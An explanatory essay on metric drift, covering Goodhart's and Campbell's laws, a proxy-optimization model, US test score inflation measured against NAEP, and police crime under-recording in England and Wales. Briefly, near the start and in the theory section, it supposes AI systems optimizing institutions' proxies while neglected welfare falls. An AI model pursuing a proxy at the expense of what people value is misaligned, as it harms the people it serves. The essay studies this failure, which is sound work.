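# Detecting society-wide metric drift when every institution's own indicators look healthy

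## How all the figures can improve while people do worse

Schools, hospitals, police forces, companies and governments publish or steer by *indicators*, numbers such as pass rates, waiting times, the share of crimes solved and GDP growth. Most indicators are also *proxies*, meaning they stand in for something harder to measure, as test scores do for learning. *Metric drift* is a growing gap between the indicators and how people fare. When one institution's indicator drifts, neighbouring institutions may well notice. It is harder to see how anyone would notice if every institution's indicators looked healthy while the public did no better, or did worse. The question comes partly from a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems work to many institutions' measures at once, but each part of the problem is older than AI.

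*Detection* is finding that people are worse off, and *attribution* is the separate job of finding which institutions or practices caused it. Detection usually needs a *check measure*, a second measure of the same outcome taken by someone who gains nothing from a good result. A second count by the same office is a weak check because the office still faces the same *stakes*, the rewards or penalties that come with an indicator, such as a budget, a promotion or a place in a ranking.

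### Goodhart and Campbell

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, the paper contains the first reference to what became "Goodhart's law". Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes him as writing that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to the money supply, which had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity. When the authorities tried to steer prices and activity by targeting the money supply, the relationship broke down. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such a relationship can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when somebody collected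 the data.

*Goodhart's law* usually refers to the broader claim that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. The best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks this broad version is wrong. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of infections is a good measure of progress against smallpox, however hard a government pushes to reduce it. On this reading, the law is a warning against targeting proxies, and the remedy is to target what one cares about.

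That is correct but incomplete, because someone has to record the smallpox cases. If a district health officer can lose his job over an outbreak, he has a reason to underreport, so the count can be wrong even though it isn't a proxy for anything. Davies grants that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had addressed that wider problem with two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted 2011). The more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt the indicator will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence is about a number that stops being informative, and Campbell's second law adds that the work being measured also gets worse.

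Campbell's evidence was, by his own description, mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, since votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while the census had decided almost nothing until shortly before he wrote. In Vietnam, the American military tried to make its reporting honest by replacing inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a deliberately cautious figure, a count of the bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to rate battalions by this count, which gave units a reason to produce bodies, and Campbell linked the pressure to the massacre at My Lai.

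### Four ways the gap opens

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimizing a metric fails. For a society with many institutions, sorting these failures by where the loss ends up is more useful.

The simplest possibility is that the indicator covers only part of the outcome. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled. The staff held quick, ineffective interviews, and the number rose without anyone recording anything false. The same thing can happen with a test, because it covers only a sample of what pupils ought to know. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to specific items on it. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. Campbell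 thought that achievement tests may be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching but lose that value when the scores become the aim of the teaching.

Staff can also change the record without changing the outcome. Some American police forces came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. An officer could improve it by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after solving the case. Outsiders would struggle to catch this because there was no independent record of complaints. Plea bargaining could also raise the rate. A burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, including, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed, some he had not committed. The false record also made sentencing less just.

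In other cases the institution does improve on its own terms, but the harm moves to people or subjects that nobody counts. Soviet planners at various times judged factories by the weight of their output or by the number of items. A nail factory made the largest nails when judged by weight and the smallest when judged by number. This harmed people who needed other sizes, but the factory's figures did not include that harm. Similarly, a school that gives an hour of music to a tested subject may raise its scores at the expense of music. This route is the most troublesome for anyone looking at society as a whole, because each institution's figures may be accurate and its gains real, so an audit of any one of them would find nothing wrong.

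Finally, an average can rise while one group does worse. If 90 people in 100 gain 2 points each on some scale and the other 10 lose 10 points each, the average rises by 0.8. When employment offices rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a practice called "creaming".

### What the theory adds

These cases show that the gap can open, but not that it must or how far it will go. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a small mathematical model of the first mechanism, the indicator that leaves things out. The model describes a person instructing an AI system, but little of the mathematics depends on that.

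The state of the world is a list of L attributes that people value, each with a minimum level. Welfare, U, rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so past some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. The optimizer receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and raises it as far as the constraint allows.

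Their first result is that if this process settles, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its floor. Suppose a neglected attribute were still above its floor. The optimizer could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute inside the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The proof doesn't require the neglected attribute to be unimportant or the optimizer to be hostile to it.

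Neglected attributes might fall to their floors without disaster if those floors are tolerable. To prove a stronger result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that for any level of welfare, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, with some technical conditions, guarantee this. Then, for any proxy and any level of welfare, optimization eventually drives welfare to that level or below if the floor of some neglected attribute is low enough. They illustrate the pattern with a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. When the proxy includes only the first two, total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. Every other choice of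 two attributes also ends in a loss.

The theorem depends heavily on the proviso about floors, which the philosopher Sven Neth challenges in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The theorem establishes that optimizing a proxy would be ruinous if things could get bad enough, but perhaps they cannot. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of welfare with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail even when welfare has such a limit.

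Neth's example illustrates the first point with two attributes. Let welfare be x + y, and let the feasible states be those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither attribute is below zero. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the society started at (3, 3), its welfare has dropped from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), its welfare has risen slightly, from 4, even though y has fallen to zero.

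From this Neth draws a replacement condition, "Actual Balance". It holds when some neglected attribute is above its floor today and any feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that people finish worse off than they began if optimization runs to its end. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). It seems to describe most rich societies reasonably well, since plenty of things that nobody measures there are in decent shape and would be badly missed, but this is a judgement about the world and not a consequence of any theorem.

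Both versions concern the long run, so neither indicates timing. Both also assume a single optimizer. Applying them to a society means treating all the institutions' indicators as one proxy, so that the neglected attributes are whatever no institution counts. But institutions obstruct each other, and one may count what another drops, so the model probably overstates how thoroughly they would deplete the neglected attributes.

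Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that welfare can rise under either of two remedies. The optimizer can hold the neglected attributes constant, or people can keep revising the proxy towards whatever matters most at the moment, provided the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to keep up. Neth answers that both remedies require people to measure the very things they adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. A more modest rule is to optimize until things get worse and then stop, which requires knowing only the direction of welfare, not its level. Neth concedes that even the direction is hard to know, because harm may arrive late and a fall may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. To use the rule, people therefore have to detect a fall in welfare and identify its cause so that they know what to stop.

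### Ten institutions and one survey

In an invented example, ten institutions, including a tax office, a hospital group and a bank, each cut costs by having the public fill in some forms that clerks used to complete. Each change gives the average adult 12 more minutes of paperwork a week. All ten institutions accurately report lower costs per case, but together their changes take up 2 hours of the average adult's week.

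A statistical office runs a time-use survey, in which people record how they spend their week. It uses a *probability sample*, where everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, unlike a panel of volunteers. Each wave covers 2,500 people, whose weekly hours of paperwork have a standard deviation of 5 hours. The standard error of the average, which is the typical size of the error from random selection, is 5/√2,500 = 0.1 hours. A change between two separate waves includes the sampling error of both, so its standard error is 0.1 × √2, about 0.14 hours.

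One institution's 0.2 hours is only 1.4 times that error. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large, up or down, in about one comparison in six. The office would need roughly 9,800 people in each wave to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. The combined 2 hours is fourteen times the error, so the office would almost certainly detect it.

The overall change is easy to see if the office compares the right years. Suppose one institution makes its change each year. Each annual comparison then shows a difference of about 0.2 hours, which a sensible statistician would ignore. The full 2-hour difference appears only in a comparison with the first wave of the survey, which must have used the same question.

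Even then, the survey doesn't show the cause. Two extra hours could come from ten small transfers, one large transfer by a single institution, or a new law that entitles more people to claim something. The office could ask people to log their time separately for each institution. If the hours for a single institution varied between people by only 1 hour, the error on a change would fall to about 0.03 hours, and the 12 minutes would be easy to detect. But someone would have had to think of those categories before the changes began, and none of the ten institutions had any reason to ask for them.

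### Kinds of check

The most direct check is an independent measure of the outcome, such as a second test that nobody teaches to. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator uncovered the coaching, and in a later, similar experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as watchdog. Campbell wanted governments to build such roles into their institutions. He also shared the common hope that several imperfect indicators together would be harder to corrupt than one, but noted that an earlier critic, Ridgeway, doubted it. Neth raises a similar doubt, that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

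An easier check is whether the figures can all be true at once. If every region reports growth above the national rate, at least one number is wrong, and an analyst can establish this from published figures alone. This check catches false or inconsistent claims, but it would not have caught the ten institutions, because their claims were all true.

*Administrative records*, the data that institutions produce in the course of their work, such as police logs or hospital codes, vary a great deal in how easily staff can distort them. A clerk can easily reclassify a burglary, but a death is much harder to hide, although the cause on the certificate is still somebody's judgement. Campbell's comparison of votes and the census suggests that the stakes matter too, and that even a poorly protected record may stay accurate as long as nothing important depends on it.

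People's own reports of crimes they have suffered, hours they have lost or their *life satisfaction* (a person's rating of their own life, usually from 0 to 10) capture harms that no institution records. Campbell also expected these reports to be manipulated. He predicted that once surveys decided the fate of local services, political organizations would campaign to get respondents to answer in a particular way, with efforts comparable to stuffing a ballot box. The results can be published as a *dashboard*, which shows a set of indicators side by side without combining them, so readers can look only at the ones they like. They can also be published as a *headline index*, which combines several indicators into one number by a stated weighting, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

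All of these tools mainly detect losses. To attribute a loss, someone has to trace it back to the practices behind it, and often no single institution has the powers or the motive to do so. This is the argument for an auditor with a duty to look across institutions. In the invented example, such an auditor could start from the missing 2 hours, demand the redesigned forms from all ten offices and add up the minutes.

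## School tests in the United States

American elementary schools in the 1980s used commercial tests to compare themselves with the rest of the country. The publisher tried out each new test on a sample of pupils, called the norm group, and the middle score in that group became the "national norm", or 50th percentile. John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that third-graders there ranked at the 65th percentile, while the state's college entrance scores were the third lowest in the country. He asked all fifty states about their results and reported in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) that none was below average.

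The problem was detectable without a new test. If more than half the pupils in every state score above the national median, then so do more than half the pupils in the nation, which is impossible. But the evidence that every state was above average was uneven. Thirty-two states tested elementary pupils statewide, and all 32 reported results above the norm. In the other eighteen, Cannell's group, Friends for Education, telephoned the largest districts, and in each state most of them claimed to be above average. In all, 2,857 of 3,503 districts, or 82%, were above the norm. That figure alone is possible, because a few very large districts could contain most of the low-scoring pupils. The contradiction depends on including the eighteen states with the 32, but most of the eighteen did well on other measures.

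The age of the norm group explains the contradiction. Pupils in 1987 were compared with a group tested in some earlier year, so they could all score above its average. Cannell understood this, but officials seldom mentioned it. Delaware, for example, reported that its pupils were "above the national average at all grade levels". When Friends for Education telephoned 180 districts to ask whether they were above the national average, only three corrected the wording.

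The arithmetic therefore showed that a claim about the present was false, but it didn't explain why pupils were beating the old norms. Publishers said that children had learned more. According to Education Week (1987), publishers set new norms only every five to seven years, so a real improvement would push scores above the norm. In a publisher's study reported by Education Week (1988), pupils who took one of these tests in 1987 scored higher than the national sample of 1981. But if schools had used the same test in the years between, the study couldn't separate better learning from greater familiarity with the test.

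Cannell doubted the publishers' explanation because tests with new norms gave the same result. The Metropolitan Achievement Test got new norms in 1984–85, and a year later Arkansas and Oklahoma, which ranked low on most other measures, scored around the 60th percentile on it. He suspected that the norm groups had included more special education pupils than the schools tested later, and that nobody had prepared the norm groups for the test. He also looked at states that made coaching difficult. California and Maine spread their questions over several versions of a test, and Wisconsin tested a sample of pupils in different schools each year. None of the three reported a gain in the latest year, whereas every state that reused the same commercial questions did.

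Three states in one year are weak evidence, and Cannell's theory was also a little too flexible. Washington, D.C.'s scores fell by 20 percentile points when it changed tests in 1986, and he took this as a sign of coaching on the old test. Scores did not fall when West Virginia and Arkansas changed tests, and he suspected that publishers had made the new tests easier. He had checked the reading difficulty of two new tests to support this, but neither state had switched to either one.

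In *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) confirmed his basic finding that elementary scores were above the norm almost everywhere. Old norms explained part of the pattern, and familiarity with test forms that schools reused every year explained more. Some of that familiarity is lost when the form changes. In a second survey by Friends for Education, described in the Los Angeles Times article *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*, only Louisiana and Arizona failed to report above-average scores, and both had recently started using new tests.

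### How the national assessment resists coaching

Measuring how much pupils had really learned required a test that schools had no reason to prepare for. The federal government had run such a test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), since 1969, but it produced no results for individual states. After Cannell's report, the Southern Regional Education Board, an association of 15 states, called for an expanded version that would allow comparisons between states (Education Week, 1988). The first state-level round, in 1990, covered about 2,500 pupils in 100 public schools in each of 40 states and territories (Education Week, 1991).

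Sampling discourages coaching for NAEP, because most classes never take the test. Each sampled pupil also answers only a fraction of the questions, so the full set can cover far more of the subject than one pupil could get through, and drilling a class on a few items does little for the state's average. Schools have little to gain from drilling, since NAEP reports no scores for pupils or schools. In 1990 the law prohibited any use of the data at school or district level, although some large urban districts now receive their own results. Trained outsiders run the sessions instead of classroom teachers, though in the state-level version they may be employees of the local district.

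The same features limit NAEP, which covers few grades, skips years and cannot identify the schools where a problem lies. It can detect that a state's own scores have drifted away from learning, but tracing the drift to its source requires other evidence.

### Measuring score inflation

*Score inflation* is the part of a gain on a test that does not reflect a gain in the learning the test stands for. Researchers estimate it by comparing the gain on a test with stakes against the gain on one without. The two tests use different scales, so each gain has to be divided by the standard deviation of pupils' scores on that test:

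inflation = (state test gain ÷ state test SD) − (NAEP gain ÷ NAEP SD)

Suppose a state's average rises by 6 points on its own test, where the standard deviation is 15, and by 3 points on NAEP, where it is 30. The gains are 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations, so the estimated inflation is the difference, 0.3 standard deviations.

Officials usually publish the percentage of pupils who pass, which is a poor way to compare progress on different tests. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.2 standard deviations. If the pass mark is the old average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 58%, but if it is 1.5 standard deviations higher, the pass rate rises only from about 7% to 10%. Two tests with different pass marks could therefore appear to show different amounts of improvement when pupils improved equally on both.

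Kentucky was an early test of the method. Its new assessment asked pupils to write out answers and complete tasks, which reformers hoped would be harder to coach than multiple choice, and the state rewarded or penalised schools largely for changes in their scores. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, compared the gains with outside tests. In fourth-grade reading, the state's scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP showed no gain. In fourth-grade mathematics, scores rose between 1992 and 1996 by about 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on NAEP, an inflation of 0.44. An earlier survey of teachers and principals, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), found that they credited their schools' first gains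 much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

The stakes were even higher in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate and the results counted towards the evaluation of teachers and principals. The state's rising scores became known as the "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the fourth-graders of 1994 with those of 1998. In reading, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and pupils of colour 0.15, which was close to the national trend. Gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across groups. Score inflation was therefore roughly 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the group.

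The state test was also misleading about inequality. Texas officials announced that minority pupils were catching up, based on their state test scores. On NAEP, the gap between black and white fourth-graders in reading was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years before. Klein and colleagues thought that schools with many poor and minority pupils might be doing the most test preparation. They also suggested a more innocent explanation. If many white pupils were already near the top of an easy test, the measured gap would narrow because their scores had little room to rise.

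In a smaller study, Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three tests in science and mathematics, a few weeks after the state's own tests. School averages on these three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with the state's reading and mathematics averages. Parents choosing among those schools by their state scores would have been choosing nearly at random with respect to the other tests. The researchers were rightly reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of Texas.

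Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) studied Chicago, which in 1996 began penalizing low-scoring schools and holding back low-scoring pupils. Scores on the test used for these decisions rose sharply compared with both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils made no comparable gain on a state test without stakes. Jacob examined individual questions and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from greater effort. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, and they moved teaching away from science and social studies, which is another case of the music-lesson problem.

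### Different content, idle pupils and real learning

A gap between two tests does not necessarily mean that one is inflated. Texas designed its test around its own curriculum, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that gains should be larger on a test that matches what schools teach. Klein and colleagues had already asked, in the study itself, how much reading and mathematics in Texas could differ from the same subjects in the rest of the country. Their question is a reasonable challenge to the curriculum explanation for a gap of 0.3, but would not be for a gap of 0.05. CRESST (2003), a research centre for testing, accepted that even meaningful gains will only partly carry over to another test, and considered simple comparisons of trends useful only when the disparity is very large.

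An older experiment avoids much of this objection. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that used one commercial test, "Test C", until 1986 and then switched to another, "Test B". Scores were in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national norm for a third-grader in spring and each 0.1 is a month of schooling. The median school's mathematics score was 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on Test B in 1987. By 1990 the median on Test B had risen to about 4.3.

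In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than on the same test four years earlier. The district had chosen both Test C and its replacement, Test B, both were conventional multiple-choice tests, and the schools' average ethnic make-up had hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that teachers had lost familiarity with Test C and gained it with Test B, not that mathematics teaching had collapsed in 1987 and recovered by 1990. Reading scores fit this explanation less well, because they fell by a similar amount on Test C but never recovered on Test B.

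Pupils may have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel version of Test B, with different questions of the same kinds, a few weeks after the official one. The parallel version didn't count either, yet the median mathematics score was at the 78th percentile on both. Practice may have offset some loss of effort, but a large loss is unlikely. Effort may well be lower on NAEP, but Klein and colleagues argued that if it is about equally low in every round, the average will be too low each time but the change between rounds will still be right.

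These results come from one grade in one district. Many districts refused to take part, and one main site withdrew weeks before testing because being identified would have been politically risky. An institution with healthy indicators has little reason to volunteer for a check like this.

Some of the learning was real, and this is the most important reply to the critics. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, examined the 2002 federal law that required every state to test pupils and penalise failing schools. It compared states where the law introduced such a system with states that already had one. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations, but the study found no gain in reading. Texas fourth-graders also improved in mathematics, gaining between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations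 on NAEP, well ahead of the nation, and still more on the state test. A second RAND team found that Texas ranked near the top on national mathematics tests when its pupils were compared with similar pupils elsewhere. Education Week (2000) noted that most of the policies credited with these results dated from before George W. Bush, who was then campaigning for president on them, became governor.

A state can inflate its scores and improve its schools in the same years. Comparing state scores with NAEP separates inflation from improvement, but it doesn't show that high stakes caused the inflation. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps disputes that they did. He points out that many of the tests in Cannell's survey carried few consequences, and blames lax security instead. His objection has some force against the 1987 evidence, but less against the evidence from Chicago, where scores on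 the two tests diverged after the city raised the stakes.

NAEP has weaknesses of its own. A state can raise its average by excluding more pupils with disabilities, and some suspected that this explained Kentucky's reading gain between 1994 and 1998. A researcher then compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's test, and the gain held up, as Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. Checking NAEP therefore depended partly on the state's own records. NAEP's national trend may also be overstated. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* compared NAEP's average gain of 1.6% of a standard deviation a year with 0.8% on TIMSS, a set of international tests in mathematics and science, and concluded that half of NAEP's gain was probably an illusion. But TIMSS covers different subjects and content, so the objection to the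 Texas study applies here too.

### The gap today

The broadest recent comparison is *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). It compares 628 two-year changes on state tests with the matching changes on NAEP, each for one state, subject and grade, between 2009 and 2024. It includes only periods in which the state kept its test and pass marks comparable, and leaves out the pandemic interval of 2019–2022. On average, the state's trend exceeded NAEP's by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. An earlier study of 26 states found a gap of 0.08 for 2003–2005.

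The gap has varied over time. It was absent in 2011–2013, and during the pandemic state scores fell slightly further than NAEP's. It returned between 2022 and 2024, when state scores rose by 0.05 on average, suggesting a modest recovery from the pandemic, while NAEP scores stayed flat. The researchers leave open how much of the difference is inflation and how much is better alignment with what the states teach.

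Researchers can't detect a gap this small in any one state. NAEP now tests about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, and the typical sampling error on a two-year change is about 0.046 standard deviations, as large as the gap. Researchers can detect the gap only by pooling hundreds of comparisons. Over a decade, five such gaps would add up to 0.25 standard deviations if nothing interrupted them, the same figure Klein and colleagues give for the benefit of small classes to third-grade readers in Tennessee. But states keep changing their tests, which breaks the series before anyone can add up the gaps. In 2013–2015, when many states adopted new standards, only 34 of 204 state series remained comparable.

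An inflated indicator can still be useful to someone who knows how its trends have compared with the check. State tests cover nearly every pupil, so they have little sampling error, and since 2015 their trends have had a correlation of about 0.6 with the true NAEP trends. The model in *Two Watches* predicts a state's NAEP change by taking the average NAEP change and adding a fraction of the difference between the state's own test gain and the average state gain. In the recent data that fraction is about 0.22, the average NAEP change is −0.008 and the average state gain is 0.041. For a state that reports a gain of 0.10, the predicted NAEP change is −0.008 + 0.22 × (0.10 − 0.041), or only about 0.005. Such predictions have a smaller typical error (0.025) than NAEP's own measurement of one state over two years (0.046). They work only as long as NAEP continues, because without it nobody could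 estimate the fraction or notice that it had changed.

NAEP's position has become less secure. In March 2025, as part of wider cuts to federal statistics, the Department of Education dismissed all but three of the roughly one hundred staff at the National Center for Education Statistics, the office that runs NAEP. Contractors do most of the work of writing, administering and scoring the tests, so the programme could continue, but with far fewer officials to supervise them. The following month, NAEP's governing board dropped several planned tests in other subjects and grades to protect the main reading and mathematics tests.

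The latest published results from those main tests are from 2024. Nationally, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by 2 points from 2022, while reading scores fell by 2 points in both fourth and eighth grade. Kentucky, whose early gains had proved heavily inflated, scored 238 in fourth-grade mathematics, level with the nation's 237 and up from 219 in 2000, according to NAEP's *2024 Mathematics State Snapshot Report*, so over the longer run its pupils did improve on a test that their teachers had not prepared them for. The next round was scheduled for early 2026, with results due in early 2027.

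## Recorded crime and the victim survey in England and Wales

The American police officers in Campbell's examples could safely leave a complaint unrecorded because nobody else kept a record of complaints. England and Wales have had a partial substitute for such a record since 1982, when interviewers first asked a sample of householders which crimes they had suffered. By 2014 this survey, now called the Crime Survey for England and Wales, sampled about 35,000 households a year. Its interviewers gain nothing from a low crime figure, so the survey can serve as a check on police records.

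Police figures include only notifiable offences, which are roughly those that a jury could try plus common assault, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*. They include crimes against shops and tourists, but only those that the police hear of and record. The survey includes crimes that victims never report, but it covers only certain offences against people who live in households.

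Since many victims never contact the police, a survey total above the police total is no evidence of bad recording. But interviewers also ask victims whether the police came to know about the crime, and the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains how the answers provide a test. Statisticians limit both series to the offences that appear in both, and then calculate:

recording ratio = crimes the police recorded ÷ crimes that, according to victims, the police knew about

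If victims' answers imply that the police knew of 500,000 burglaries and the police recorded 400,000, the ratio of recorded to known burglaries is 0.8. Police counts also include crimes against businesses and children, which statisticians cannot remove and which push the ratio up. If that error stays about the same from year to year, changes in the ratio are still informative.

### How the gap came to light

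Until 1999 the ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. In 2002 a new national standard told officers to record a crime if, on the balance of probability, the victim's account described one, whatever they thought of the evidence. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, audited the forces' compliance four times between 2003 and 2007. The ratio rose above 0.9 by 2004, then fell to about 0.7 by 2012–13.

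Crime was falling in these years, and the decline in recording made it appear to fall faster. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published both sets of figures until April 2012, when the Office for National Statistics took over. Nine months later, it published a comparison of the two trends. Recorded offences had fallen by 33% and the survey's measure by 17%, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. If both started at 100, they ended at 67 and 83, and 67 ÷ 83 is about 0.81. So the police were recording about a fifth less crime than they would have under their earlier practice, assuming that victims reported as often as before. The chief constables' association, ACPO (2013), replied that the comparison offered only hypotheses and that British crime recording remained among the best in the world.

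The trends could not show what officers were doing. Evidence of that came partly by chance, after James Patrick, a constable in London's Metropolitan Police, went to see his MP about a disciplinary case. The MP, Bernard Jenkin, chaired the House of Commons Public Administration Committee. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), Patrick described reports in one London borough that showed a 400% increase in street robberies. A few days later, the same reports showed no increase in robbery but a large one in "theft-snatch", a category that the Home Office did not recognise. He had also examined decisions to "no-crime" rapes, which means cancelling the record because new information shows that no crime took place. He judged about 80% of these decisions to be wrong, and estimated that the force was under-recording rape and other serious sexual offences by 22–25%.

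Rodger Patrick, a retired chief inspector, listed other ways to reduce recorded crime. Officers could disbelieve the victim, record a theft as lost property, or count break-ins to six cars in one street as a single crime. He also described "skewing", in which a force with a burglary target moves detectives from rape or child protection to burglary, harming victims the target does not cover.

In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, removed the "National Statistics" quality label from the police figures but not from the survey. It cited "accumulating evidence" of unreliable data, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014). The authority's *Statistics on Crime in England and Wales* shows that it had also assessed the crime statistics in April 2011. By then the ratio had already been falling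 for several years.

### The audit of 2014

The strongest evidence came from *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects police forces. HMIC asked all 43 forces for their incident logs for the year to October 2013. That period ended before HMIC announced the inspection, so officers could not have changed their habits in response. Auditors sampled the logs, listened to recordings of calls and decided under the national rules whether each caller had described a crime. They then looked for a matching crime record.

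The auditors identified 6,880 reported crimes that the police should have recorded. After weighting the sample to match the national mix of crimes, they estimated that the police had recorded 81%, give or take 2 percentage points. From that rate, HMIC estimated that more than 800,000 reported crimes a year went unrecorded. The unrecorded share was 33% for violence, 26% for sexual offences, 14% for criminal damage and 11% for burglary.

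The national estimate excluded some of the worst recording. Specialist units, including those that protect children and vulnerable adults, often kept reports on their own computer systems, and the police had recorded only 500 of the 912 crimes that auditors found there. Reports made in person may leave nothing to audit. An inspector at a police station counter happened to hear a clerk tell a woman that the theft of her phone could not count as a crime without the phone's serial number, and the clerk ignored the handbag and £40 stolen with it.

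Auditors also reviewed 3,246 no-crime decisions and found 664 of them wrong, including 220 of the 1,077 that concerned rape. The 20% error rate was far below the 80% that Patrick had found in London. His estimate of total under-recording was much closer to the audit's figure for sexual offences, though he calculated it differently. The audit gave little support to the claim that officers routinely downgraded crimes, since 96% of the records it checked were in the correct category, but a national average could still conceal bad practice in particular boroughs. Many forces contributed only about 100 crimes to the sample, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way for a single force. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence of a national failure than of which forces were responsible.

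The survey's recording ratio for 2013–14 was also about 0.81. HMIC treated this as confirmation, though it noted that the two samples were not directly comparable. The agreement supports the finding that much crime went unrecorded, but the exact match was partly coincidence, because the ratio depends on whom the survey leaves out.

### How much the targets explain

Jenkin's committee called the evidence that targets distorted crime recording "incontrovertible", and in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Administration Select Committee* (2014), Jenkin named targets as the main reason for misrecording. HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. It wrote to 20 of the committee's witnesses, but none supplied evidence that HMIC considered substantive.

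In one example found by HMIC's inspectors, an assistant chief constable whose force had a target for reducing burglary, robbery and similar crimes had emailed all staff telling them to investigate such reports before recording them. In an online survey, about a fifth of the officers and staff who made recording decisions said they had felt pressure not to record a crime in the previous six months. Respondents chose to take part, so the true proportion may be lower.

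The inspectorate examined the 1,159 crimes that officers had logged as incidents but never recorded. It attributed about half to inadequate supervision, 21% to ignorance of the rules, and over a quarter to the police or the victim losing touch or giving up. This last group included victims whom officers wrongly disbelieved. Frontline staff in 34 of the 43 forces had received no basic training in recording. These categories do not rule out pressure from targets, because "inadequate supervision" included cases in which nobody gave a good reason for not recording the crime. When a log gives no reason, inspectors cannot tell from it whether the officer was careless or under pressure.

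In almost 3,000 incidents from eight forces, HMIC found no crime that officers should have left unrecorded. These one-sided errors need not be deliberate. An officer who does nothing leaves a crime unrecorded, so ignorance and overwork would also tend to lower the count. When South Wales Police asked call-handlers to record crimes at once, inexperienced staff recorded too many, and at the peak the force later cancelled 28% of one group of violent crimes.

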